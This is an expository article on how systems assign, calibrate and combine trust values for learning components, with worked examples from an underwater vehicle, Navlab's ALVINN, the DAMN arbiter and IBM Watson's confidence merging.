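# Trust management for learning components: how a system weighs, combines and acts on their outputs

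## What a trust manager has to do

Trust management is the part of a system's design that determines how far to rely on the outputs of its learning components, the parts whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules a programmer wrote. Examples include a neural network that detects pedestrians and a language model that answers customers' questions. Learning components are sometimes wrong, and a wrong output usually looks much like a right one. A trust manager therefore gives each output a trust value, which is one number or a few that represent how far to rely on that output for a particular use, and the system acts on those values. No standard design goes by this name, but the same work appears as arbitration in robotics, run-time assurance in aviation, selective prediction in machine learning and metacognition in research on cognitive architectures.

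*I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen, 2017) and *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Leu and Merrick, 2016) survey a different subject, trust between people and machines and what raises or lowers it. In computer security, "trust management" means checking credentials, such as whether a certificate entitles its holder to open a file. By extension, it also means scoring the devices on a network, as in *Trust in Edge-Enabled IoT Security* (2026).

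### Three networks on an underwater vehicle

In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues describe a vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the ocean floor. One neural network reads a forward sonar and outputs the distance and size of the nearest obstacle. Another reads a side sonar and outputs the distance to the pipe and the vehicle's heading relative to it. A neural controller uses both sets of readings to steer. The vehicle has to follow the pipe at a constant distance and avoid obstacles without losing the pipe.

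Suppose the water turns murky. The obstacle detector reports a large object dead ahead, which calls for a wide turn. But the pipeline detector's readings put the vehicle already near the limit of its range from the pipe, which is a reason not to turn wide. The controller outputs a shallow turn that meets neither need. The shallow turn may end in a collision if the object is real. If the object is only a smear on a blurry sonar image, a wide turn would lose the pipe unnecessarily.

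A trust manager has four jobs. First, it assigns a trust value to each output, using monitors, which are components that check another component's inputs, inner state or outputs while the system runs. Second, it routes, which means choosing which component receives an input or where an output goes next. For example, a vehicle with a slower, more careful detector could send the doubtful sonar image there. Some systems leave this choice to another learned component, a practice called gating. Third, it combines the trust values into a result that informs the decision. Fourth, it either acts on the output or defers, which means passing the decision to a fallback. The fallback can be a person, a slower method or a safe default.

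Ruchkin and colleagues propose monitors that check the assumptions behind a safety proof rather than judging the steering directly. The engineers had already used a verification tool to prove that the vehicle completes its mission safely if certain assumptions hold, such as that the pipeline detector's error stays within a bound or that the vehicle responds to commands as its mathematical model predicts. Each monitor estimates the probability that one of these assumptions still holds. Combining the estimates takes some care because not every assumption matters at every moment. While the forward detector reports no obstacle, the controller doesn't use its distance estimate, so an error in that estimate is harmless, but a missed obstacle is still dangerous.

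### Calibration

A trust value needs a meaning that holds outside the component that produced it, and calibration provides one. A component is calibrated if 90% of the outputs to which it gives a trust value of 0.9 are right, and likewise for every other value. To check this, an engineer takes cases with known answers, sorts them into bins by trust value, and compares the mean trust value in each bin with the share of outputs that were right. The average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin, is the expected calibration error.

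Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, did this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, on 2,816 English medical exam questions with four options each. The model's confidence averaged 0.948 and its accuracy was 0.561. On more than two thirds of the questions its confidence exceeded 0.99, and about a third of those answers were wrong. Mariya then applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities, with the number fitted on one half of the questions. On the other half the result looked like this:

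| Mean confidence after scaling | Share of answers right | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.37 | 19 |
| 0.36 | 0.32 | 180 |
| 0.45 | 0.36 | 277 |
| 0.55 | 0.47 | 244 |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 248 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 271 |
| 0.83 | 0.92 | 169 |

The weighted gap in these rows is about 0.05, and over 20 random splits the average error fell from 0.388 to 0.068. One parameter therefore removed most of the error, but the model is now underconfident in the last row. A system that acted only when confidence was above 0.9 would defer on all 169 of those questions, even though the model answered 92% of them correctly.

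Larger models have this problem too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) measured frontier models' stated confidence on a scale of 0 to 100. For answers rated 90 or higher, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence averaged about 98, but it was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5's confidence was much closer to its accuracy. It averaged about 94 on such answers, and 89% to 95% of them were right, depending on the test condition.

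Calibration alone does not make a trust value useful. If a component reports its average accuracy as the confidence for every output, it is perfectly calibrated, but the trust manager cannot use those confidences to decide which outputs to doubt. Mariya's other model, Jais-adapted-7B-chat, came close to this on the same English questions. Its calibration error after scaling was 0.042, lower than Qwen's, but most of its confidences were just above the level of a random guess, and they ranked right answers above wrong ones poorly. A common measure of ranking, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores would give 0.5. Jais scored 0.600 and Qwen 0.734.

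The opposite failure also occurs, when scores rank problems usefully but are far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and then attempt them. The estimates averaged 0.617, but the model resolved only nine, or 10%. Its AUROC was still 0.714, and the 17 problems with estimates of 0.75 or more yielded four of the nine solutions, while the other 70 yielded five. Nine successes are too few to support a firm claim about ranking, and the model had picked the problems itself. Still, routing, such as deciding which problem gets computing time first, can work with scores that only rank well, whereas a fixed threshold for acting also requires the scores to match actual success rates.

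### Confidence under distribution shift

Engineers calibrate a component on data they already have. Distribution shift, a difference between that data and the inputs the component receives in use, can make the trust value unreliable as well as the output. The same network produces both the answer and the confidence score, and nothing in training ensures that the score falls as far as accuracy does on unfamiliar inputs.

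Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, measured how far confidence falls when the language changes. They tested 25 language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option of a query. Routers and safety filters compare such probabilities directly with a threshold. For each model, they found the lowest threshold at which accepted answers were 95% accurate in English. The models then acted on 85% of the English items, a share known as coverage. With the same threshold on the same items in Tamil, coverage was 80% and accuracy among accepted answers was 90%, so the error rate had doubled. Confidence fell and the models deferred more often, but not enough to maintain accuracy. Across 13 languages, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average and confidence by 1.8.

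The models varied widely around the averages. Eight of the 25, all built on the same base model, lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. A model's accuracy in English did little to predict its loss in Tamil. A cheap test set translated by a language model might not have revealed the large losses either, because models scored higher on such translations than on human translations of the same items in all 23 comparisons.

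Resetting the threshold for each language restores accuracy but can reduce coverage. Du and colleagues did this with 500 labelled items per language and brought accuracy on new items back to 94.9%. In Tamil, however, restoring 95% accuracy cut coverage to 60%, because the scores had also become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The options are weaker without labelled data from the new conditions. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks and tested them under realistic changes, such as a different hospital scanner. Adding a few unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data improved calibration under shift on every task, but often worsened it on familiar data. The added photographs probably lower confidence on all images, which helps where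 the classifier was overconfident and hurts where it was not.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose now that the trust manager does have p, the probability that an output is right. Acting on the output costs nothing if it is right and E if it is wrong, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)E. Deferring costs D in every case. Acting is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

(1 − p)E ≤ D, which rearranges to p ≥ 1 − D/E.

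This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. With E = 100 and D = 5, the threshold is 0.95. If the person who takes over is busy and D rises to 20, the threshold drops to 0.80. At exactly the threshold, both choices have the same expected loss, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that the system may do either. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) adds that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability falls. With a threshold of 0.80, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

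Some errors are usually worse than others, so different actions need different probability thresholds. Suppose the underwater vehicle's penalty is 100 for hitting an obstacle, 10 for losing the pipe by dodging an obstacle that isn't there, and 5 for stopping to wait for an operator. To minimise its expected penalty, the vehicle should hold course if the chance of a real obstacle is below 5%, stop and wait if it is between 5% and 50%, and turn away if it is higher.

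The weak point of Chow's rule is its reliance on p. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no practical system has. In the Tamil figures, 10% of accepted answers are wrong, so at E = 100 each accepted answer costs 10 on average, twice the cost of deferring. An operator with those costs would do better to switch the models off in Tamil than to keep the English threshold.

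*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes exam instructions that ask a model to apply Chow's rule itself, expressed in points: answer only if more than t confident, with one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave similar instructions to models mostly from 2025 and varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100. The models still answered almost every question. Wang and colleagues then had separate code make the decision by comparing each model's stated confidence with the correct threshold. On a set of very hard expert questions, with penalties of 10 and above, this raised the scores of all ten models; GPT-5 mini went from −0.537 to −0.087 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. This result favours keeping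 the trust manager separate from the component it manages. However, no model reached zero, the score for never answering, because the stated confidences were far too high.

### The risk-coverage curve

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores rank the outputs well, lowers the error rate among those that remain. The risk-coverage curve plots that error rate against coverage. Mariya's results on the English medical questions include five points on this curve for each model. The middle column, calculated from Qwen's points, gives the error rate within each additional fifth of the questions.

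| Coverage | Qwen: error among answered | Qwen: error in the added fifth | Jais: error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 44.8% |
| 40% | 21.7% | 34% | 55.1% |
| 60% | 30.8% | 49% | 59.0% |
| 80% | 38.6% | 62% | 61.5% |
| 100% | 43.9% | 65% | 63.1% |

Qwen's curve is steep, so deferral helps a lot. Jais's curve is nearly flat until the last step, and even among the most confident fifth of its answers, almost half are wrong.

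Chow's rule applies to each output, not to the average of everything accepted, so a threshold chosen from such a curve to hit a target average error rate will generally be too loose. Suppose E = 100 and D = 40, so that acting is better than deferring when the chance of error is below 40%. At 60% coverage Qwen's error rate is 30.8%, which is under the limit. But Qwen gets 49% of the questions added between 40% and 60% coverage wrong, so deferring on those would be better. Raising coverage from 40% to 60% increases the average loss per question from 32.7 to 34.5.

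Recalibrating the scores does not improve a flat curve, because the curve depends on how the scores rank the cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling, which changes the scores' values, improved calibration but not this ranking. Improving the curve requires a score that ranks the cases differently, or a better component.

### Combining values depends on independence

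When one output falls short of the threshold for acting, the system can seek a second opinion. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and two calibrated modules each give 0.9 to the same answer. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If the modules' errors are independent, meaning that, given the true answer, a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other, the odds multiply to 81 to 1. The combined probability is then about 0.99, and the system should act. If the second module merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.9 and the system should defer. The reported numbers are the same in both cases, so the system can't decide whether to act from them alone.

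Wrongly treating modules as independent has the opposite effect when they answer different questions and the system needs all of them to be right. Two independent assumptions that each hold with probability 0.9 hold together with probability 0.81, but if a single cause breaks both or neither, they hold together with probability 0.9. Multiplying the probabilities would then make the vehicle too cautious, whereas multiplying the odds of two modules that echo each other makes it take too much risk. Shared causes of failure are common. On the underwater vehicle, one blurry sonar image can produce a false obstacle, hide a real one and make the distance estimate meaningless, which is why Ruchkin and colleagues model each component's assumptions jointly.

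A follow-up paper, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021), tested several ways of combining two monitors to predict whether a system would stay safe. On a standard control problem, a car climbing a hill, multiplying the monitors' outputs cut the calibration error to 0.129, from 0.285 and 0.241 for the monitors alone. On the underwater vehicle, multiplying gave 0.107 against 0.111 for the better monitor, a difference well within the spread between runs. A formula fitted to records of both monitors together did somewhat better there, at 0.079.

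Voting among many models is also limited by the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports a similar shortfall for infectious-disease forecasts. Averaging them gave a 34% improvement, but would have given 97% if their errors had been independent and unbiased.

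*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the limit. If the correlation between voters is γ, the vote share of n voters varies from case to case about as much as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. At γ = 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent in this sense to about ten independent ones. Even so, Roschewitz and colleagues found that groups of three classifiers were better calibrated under shift than single ones, especially when they calibrated each classifier before merging.

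The trust manager needs an estimate of how the components' errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies language models as judges of other models' answers, computes these correlations from cases with trusted labels, which requires every judge to have voted on the same cases. Ruchkin and colleagues would ideally calibrate each monitor on separate data so that different teams can build the monitors independently, but data collected that way don't show when monitors fail together.

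## Choosing between road-following networks on Navlab

When several components produce outputs for the same task, a trust manager can use one output and discard the rest. Carnegie Mellon University did this in the early 1990s on Navlab, a Chevrolet van it had converted into a self-driving test vehicle. The van had colour cameras, a scanning laser rangefinder and three computer workstations. A person could still drive it normally, and this driving provided the training data for its steering software.

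Navlab's road-following software was ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), developed by Dean Pomerleau. Its input was a road image reduced to 30 rows of 32 pixels. The pixel values fed a small layer of hidden units, which computed intermediate values and passed them to 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. In a good output, activity peaked at the direction to steer and fell off smoothly across the neighbouring units.

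Pomerleau's *ALVINN* introduced the first version of the network, which learned from simulated road images. His *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described methods that let the network learn from a person's driving in under five minutes. By the time his book *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1993) came out, ALVINN held the distance record for uninterrupted autonomous driving, 21.2 miles of highway in traffic at up to 55 miles per hour.

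### One network for each kind of road

Each network trained quickly because it learned only one kind of road. In the doctoral thesis *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) found that the hidden units of a network trained on an unmarked single-lane road mostly responded to road-shaped regions in particular parts of the image, while those of a network trained on a highway responded to the painted lines. A one-lane network therefore has the wrong detectors for a two-lane street and often steers badly there. Pomerleau trained separate networks for separate conditions, so the vehicle needed an arbitrator to choose among them.

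The first arbitrator relied on a map. A person marked where the road changed, such as from one lane to two, and the arbitrator switched networks when the vehicle crossed a mark. Navlab used it to drive half a mile through a suburb, crossing three intersections, swerving around parked cars and stopping one metre from its destination. But the arbitrator needed a detailed map and the vehicle's accurate position. It also classed each network as either suitable or unsuitable for a road type, so it could not help choose between a video network and a laser network trained for the same road.

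Pomerleau wanted to derive a trust value from the network itself, and first tried using the shape of its output. The further the 30 output values were from forming a single smooth peak, the lower the trust value. In trials on different roads, this distance had an average correlation of 0.82 with the steering error, the difference between the network's steering and a person's. The method also let ALVINN switch smoothly from the video network to the laser network when the camera signal failed.

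A network can still produce a clean output on a strange image, though. Pomerleau trained a network on artificial roads with unbroken lane lines, then gave it an image with a large piece of the right-hand line missing. The output was slightly closer to the ideal hill than on a normal image. Steering straight ahead was a reasonable response, but a gap like that can mark an exit ramp, and the output did not show that the image was unusual.

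### Rebuilding the image

Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* describes the next method, which adds a second set of 960 output units to each driving network, one for each input pixel. During training, the network learns to use the same hidden units to produce the driver's steering direction and to reproduce the input image. There are far fewer hidden units than pixels, so they can't store an arbitrary image. They come to encode what the training images had in common, such as the position and angle of the road's edges, so the network reconstructs images of unfamiliar roads inaccurately.

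While the vehicle drives, each network turns the current image I into a steering direction and a rebuilt image R. The system then computes the correlation between the two images:

ρ(I, R) = (mean of I × R − mean of I × mean of R) / (σ_I σ_R)

I × R is the pixel-by-pixel product of the images, and σ_I and σ_R are the standard deviations of their pixel values. The trust value is ρ. The arbitrator runs all the networks in parallel and steers with the one with the highest ρ.

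A row of four pixels shows how ρ behaves. With road as 1 and grass as 0, suppose a network trained on a narrow road receives (0, 1, 1, 0) and rebuilds it as (0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2). The rebuilt row has less contrast but the same pattern. The numerator is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 and the denominator is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so ρ is 1. Pomerleau chose correlation because the brightness and contrast of the input and rebuilt images can differ even on a familiar road. If the road widens to (1, 1, 1, 0) while the network still rebuilds the narrow one, the correlation drops to 0.58.

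The main test took a network trained on a one-lane road along a quarter-mile route that began as a single lane and ended as a two-lane street. Pomerleau found a correlation of 0.92 between the reconstruction error, 1 − ρ, and the steering error along the route. That is impressive for such a simple method, but I would interpret it cautiously.

 

Both errors rise sharply where the road changes, so much of the correlation may come from that change rather than from detecting moments of high error on a single kind of road. The thesis also reports a correlation of 0.90 for the shape of the same network's output, so rebuilding the image added little on this stretch. The extra output units did matter, since an earlier version without them, which rebuilt the image by running the hidden values backwards through the input connections, reached only 0.76.

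The second test is more relevant to arbitration. Pomerleau ran a one-lane network and a two-lane network on images of both roads, and each network had a low reconstruction error on its own road and a high error on the other road. Navlab drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour by selecting the network whose reconstruction best matched the camera image. Pomerleau does not report how many selections were wrong.

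The system also drove faster when the match was good. When the map showed an intersection ahead, the system took a sudden rise in reconstruction error as a sign that the vehicle had reached it.

ρ can be used to pick the best network, but because it is not calibrated, it can't show by itself that none of them is fit to drive. To detect that case, an engineer would have to set a threshold from recorded steering errors.

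### When a good match accompanies bad steering

The match measures how familiar an image is, which doesn't always show whether the steering is right. Pomerleau found a harmless example of this with the earlier version of the method. On a left turn sharper than most in the training data, the network steered correctly but the reconstruction error rose, so a trust manager would have rated a correct output as less reliable.

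The published results show no case of the dangerous error, in which the reconstructed image matches well but the steering is bad, but it could happen. Suppose a network reconstructs an image perfectly except for an object that covers 10 of the 960 pixels. If those pixels are two standard deviations brighter than average in the real image but only average in the reconstruction, the correlation ρ is still about 0.98. Missing the object barely lowers ρ, even if it is a post in the middle of the lane and matters a great deal for steering.

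Pomerleau tested the network on an unfamiliar fork, and the rebuilt image showed two roads on top of each other. If the training drive had included many forks, the network might have rebuilt them well, but the correct branch would still depend on the destination, which is not in the image. The shape of the output could help here, because ALVINN tended to produce two hills instead of one at forks. For strange images, trust based on output shape can be too high and trust based on reconstruction too low, so Pomerleau suggested that combining the two values might give the most accurate estimate, although both could miss the post in the lane.

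The network's design also has a weakness, because the quality of the rebuilt image can depend on hidden units that have almost no effect on steering, even when reconstruction and steering share a hidden layer. Pomerleau trained a tiny network with four hidden units on two road images that both called for driving straight ahead. Two of the units encoded the steering direction. The other two encoded which image it was, and their connections to the steering output were close to zero. Pomerleau considered separating the two groups of units completely to keep reconstruction from interfering with steering, but left open whether the match between the rebuilt and original images would still predict steering errors.

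### Priorities, gates and votes

Selecting by reconstruction was one of several ways to arbitrate among modules on a robot. The simplest is a fixed priority. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes the subsumption architecture, which builds a robot's control system in layers. From the bottom up, the first three layers avoid contact with objects, wander, and head for distant places. A higher layer can replace a lower layer's inputs or block its outputs, but the lower layer keeps running, so the robot still does something sensible if the higher layer produces nothing in time. The designer decides in advance which layers can override which, so the system uses no trust values. Kaminka points out in the lecture notes *Introduction to Intelligent, Cognitive, and Knowledge-Based Systems* that the information in an overridden command is lost.

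In a mixture of experts, which Jacobs and colleagues published in 1991, a neural network learns to do the arbitration. This gating network receives the same input as the expert networks and gives each expert i a weight g_i. The output is the weighted sum

o = Σ g_i o_i

where o_i is the output of expert i. The weights are usually positive and add up to 1. The experts and the gating network train together. When an expert does better than average on an example, its weight for such examples goes up, and the larger its weight, the more it learns from them. The experts therefore specialise without anyone having to decide beforehand which expert gets which kind of road.

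Pomerleau had practical objections to using weighted experts for driving. Adding an expert for a new road could mean retraining the whole system, including on images from all the old roads. The weights are also relative, so if two experts both perform badly on a snow-covered road, their weights still add up to 1 and the system still produces a steering command. With reconstruction, engineers can train each network alone and add it later, and a poor match from every network serves as a warning.

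The third approach is voting. *DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997) describes the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, which ran on the Navlab vehicles. Independent modules called behaviours each handle one concern, such as avoiding obstacles or following the road. Each behaviour votes on every available steering arc, from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour), rather than sending a single command. An arbiter multiplies each vote by its behaviour's weight, adds up the results for each arc and chooses the arc with the highest total. ALVINN was easy to include because its 30 output units already amounted to scores for 30 steering directions.

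Suppose there is a tree straight ahead, with slightly more room on its left, while the road and the goal both lie to the right. With made-up votes and weights, the arbiter might have this to work with:

| Behaviour (weight) | Hard left | Soft left | Straight | Soft right | Hard right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles (0.5) | 0.4 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Follow road (0.25) | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
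| Seek goal (0.25) | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Weighted total | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Soft right wins, and the vehicle passes the tree and stays on the road.

Suppose each behaviour sends only its top choice, as a number from −2 for hard left to +2 for hard right, and the arbiter takes the weighted average. Obstacle avoidance sends −1 and the other two send +1, so the result is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0. The vehicle drives straight into the tree, although no behaviour chose that arc and one voted against it as strongly as it could. A mixture of experts with these weights would do the same if each expert's output were a single steering angle. If the outputs were hills like ALVINN's, the weighted sum would have two peaks with a dip between them, and the system could still choose a side.

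Fixed priority also avoids the tree if obstacle avoidance comes first. But the vehicle then goes soft left, away from the road, because the arbitrator has no information that soft right was nearly as safe. With voting, that second-best option can still be chosen.

Voting has its own weakness, since a behaviour with a small weight can't veto anything. Suppose the road and the goal both lie straight ahead, past the tree, so road following and goal seeking each vote 1.0 for straight, 0.4 for soft right and less for every other arc. If obstacle avoidance votes as before but with a weight of only 0.25, straight scores 0.50 and soft right 0.45, and the vehicle hits the tree. In tests, DAMN reached its goals without collisions when obstacle avoidance and goal seeking had weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and when they had weights of 0.9 and 0.1. This is some evidence that the exact weights don't matter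 much, but only for settings in which obstacle avoidance dominates.

The real arbiter also smooths the totals across neighbouring arcs before it picks the highest, to avoid jerky steering. This reintroduces a little of the averaging. If each total in the table became half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, straight ahead would rise from −0.25 to 0.11. Smoothing is therefore safe only when the arcs are much narrower than the gaps between obstacles and the blocked directions span several arcs.

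DAMN's weights express priority more than trust, since a user sets them before the run. A separate mode manager can change them during the run according to which behaviours are currently relevant and reliable, and it could in principle use a trust value such as ALVINN's reconstruction match to do so. Rosenblatt's doctoral thesis, also titled *DAMN* (1997), adds the option of having behaviours rate possible states of the world instead of steering commands. The arbiter then works out which action best serves those ratings.

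The steering arbiter always picks some arc, however poor the best total is, and has no verified controller to switch to. An early version partly compensated by multiplying the maximum speed by the winning total, so with a limit of 20 miles per hour the vehicle in the table would pass the tree at 14. A later version gave speed its own arbiter. Each behaviour output a maximum speed and the arbiter used the lowest, so any single behaviour could slow the vehicle down, whatever its weight in the steering vote.

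## One confidence from many scorers in IBM Watson

Users of DAMN set its weights by hand, which is practical with a few behaviours. IBM's Watson had more than 50 scoring components and learned their weights from old quiz questions. In February 2011 it won a televised match of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the best players in the show's history.

On the show, three contestants see a clue, and the first to press a buzzer gets to answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and lets the other two try to answer. Contestants can stay silent, so Watson needed a trust value for its best answer before the buzzers opened, which happened on average about three seconds after the clue appeared.

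### Candidates and scorers

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes DeepQA, the software behind Watson, as a pipeline in which no single component decides the answer. It first parses the clue and looks for a word that gives the type of answer, such as "country". Several search engines and databases then supply documents and entries, from which the system extracts a few hundred candidate answers. This stage favours quantity because no later stage can recover an answer missing from the list. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues, so on the other 15% or so even perfect scoring would rarely have helped.

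A filter that takes little compute cuts the list to about 100 candidates. For each remaining candidate, the system searches again with the candidate added to the clue, and the scorers rate the passages it finds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Watson's DeepQA Architecture*, the scorers could be learning components or hand-written rules.

One clue asked who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, and the search found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A scorer that counts shared words rates Ford and Nixon almost equally. Another scorer compares grammatical structure and rates Nixon higher, because Nixon received the pardon. Other scorers check dates or places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in 1594, a date scorer ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, but not Cervantes.

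### Merging the evidence

The scores were a mix of probabilities, counts and categories with no common scale, and many scorers produced no score for a given clue. Gondek, Lally and colleagues describe how the final stage turned the scores into one confidence in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*.

DeepQA has to merge different names for the same answer into one candidate. "John F. Kennedy" may have good support in a database and "J.F.K." in newspaper text, and neither gets full credit while they are separate candidates. But if the system merges "J.F.K." with "John F. Kennedy International Airport" and keeps the airport's name, it turns a right answer into a wrong one. DeepQA therefore ranks the candidates before merging and normally keeps the higher-ranked name.

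A candidate can also have several scores from the same scorer, one for each passage. For some scorers, DeepQA keeps the best score. For many others, it sorts the scores from high to low and adds the first, half the second, a quarter of the third and so on. A candidate with one passage at 0.9 gets 0.9, while one with four passages at 0.3 each gets 0.56. A plain sum would put the second candidate ahead, with 1.2.

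Each score then becomes a feature, a number that the ranking model takes as input. DeepQA adds a second version of each feature that shows how the candidate compares with the others for the same clue. For example, being a country is weak evidence if most of the candidates are countries and strong evidence if only one is. DeepQA also adds a flag for each missing score, because having no date to check is different from having a date that doesn't fit.

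### Learning the weights

The ranking model is a logistic regression. For a candidate with features x₁ to x_M, the confidence is

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + Σ βₘxₘ))

where βₘ is the weight of feature m and β₀ is a constant. The weighted sum can be any number, and the logistic function converts it to a value between 0 and 1. IBM fitted the weights on about 25,000 past clues, which gave 5.7 million pairs of a clue and a candidate, each with 550 features and a label of right or wrong.

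Here is the pardon clue with three scorers and made-up scores and weights, with β₀ = −5.5:

| Scorer (weight) | Nixon | Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words (2) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Grammatical structure (4) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Right type of answer (1.5) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted sum plus β₀ | 1.0 | −1.8 |
| Confidence | 0.73 | 0.14 |

Two of the three scorers don't distinguish between the candidates, but the third does and has a large weight. If a poor parse of the sentence lowered Nixon's structure score to 0.5, Nixon would still rank first, with a confidence of 0.45.

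Fitting all the weights together also partly corrects for overlap between scorers. Suppose an engineer adds an exact copy of the structure scorer. If the copy also gets a weight of 4, Nixon's confidence rises to 0.985 with no new evidence. If the engineer retrains the model instead, the two copies share the original weight and the confidence stays at about 0.73. The training clues show which scorers tend to be right and wrong together, information that separately calibrated monitors lack.

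DeepQA repeats the ranking in seven phases. An early phase keeps the best 100 candidates and a later one the best five, so that the model can focus on distinguishing close candidates. Another phase passes evidence between related candidates. When a clue asked for the country served by Sunan International Airport, most texts placed the airport in Pyongyang, and this phase counted Pyongyang's evidence towards North Korea.

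### Accuracy and coverage

IBM measured Watson by its precision, the share of attempted clues that it got right, at different levels of coverage. These are points on risk-coverage curves, with precision in place of error:

| System or player | Share answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, IBM's earlier system | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT | 100% | 13% |
| DeepQA, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| DeepQA, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
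| Typical human winners | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings in 2004 | 62% | 92% |

The human rows aren't directly comparable with the others, because a person's share counts only the clues on which that person buzzed in first.

Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013), in *Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, report that the full system answered 71.1% of 3,508 unseen clues correctly when it had to answer all of them. Without any of the evidence scorers, it answered 50.0% correctly. Removing any one scorer never lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point. Removing all 16 scorers that checked the type of answer lowered it by nearly five points, and the best of those 16 alone could recover three of those points.

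This is good evidence that the scorers overlapped and that Watson did not depend on any single one. It is weaker evidence that Watson could tolerate a faulty scorer during a match. IBM's practice was to retrain the model after each change, so the remaining scorers could take over the missing one's weight. If a scorer began producing bad scores mid-match, the model would still give it the old weight.

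Gondek and colleagues compared the full merging stage with a baseline that used a single logistic regression. The full stage raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and precision at 70% coverage by 5.9 points. Better handling of missing scores accounted for 2.4 points of the accuracy gain, and the extra phases for 1.6. Brown and colleagues put the total accuracy gain at 4.4 points. The baseline already learned its weights, so these figures measure the effect of the refinements, not how much worse equal weights would have been.

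### When to buzz

Murdock and Tesauro explain in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson* that Watson buzzed if its confidence exceeded a threshold set by a separate game-strategy component. For most of a game, the threshold was about 50%. Chow's rule gives the same figure for a clue worth V, because a right answer adds V to the score, a wrong answer subtracts V, and silence leaves the score unchanged.

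But silence has another cost, because an opponent may answer instead. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, calculated its effect on the chance of winning the game. Let G be the gain from a right answer and N the change from staying silent, which is negative. A wrong answer costs G and also leaves the clue to the opponents, for a total of about N − G. Buzzing at confidence c is better when

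cG + (1 − c)(N − G) ≥ N, which rearranges to c ≥ G / (2G − N).

For an average human contestant early in a game, a $1,000 clue has a G of about 3.25 percentage points and an N of about −0.96, so the threshold is 0.44 and the contestant should buzz with the weaker Nixon answer above. Watson's designers still kept its default threshold near 50%, because Watson was slightly overconfident around that level and its wrong answers there often revealed the right one to opponents.

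After an opponent answers wrongly, the threshold for a $1,000 clue rises from 0.44 to about 0.67 if human contestants tend to miss the same clues, because the wrong answer is a sign that the clue is hard. If their errors are independent, the threshold rises only to about 0.49. IBM treated Watson's errors as independent of people's.

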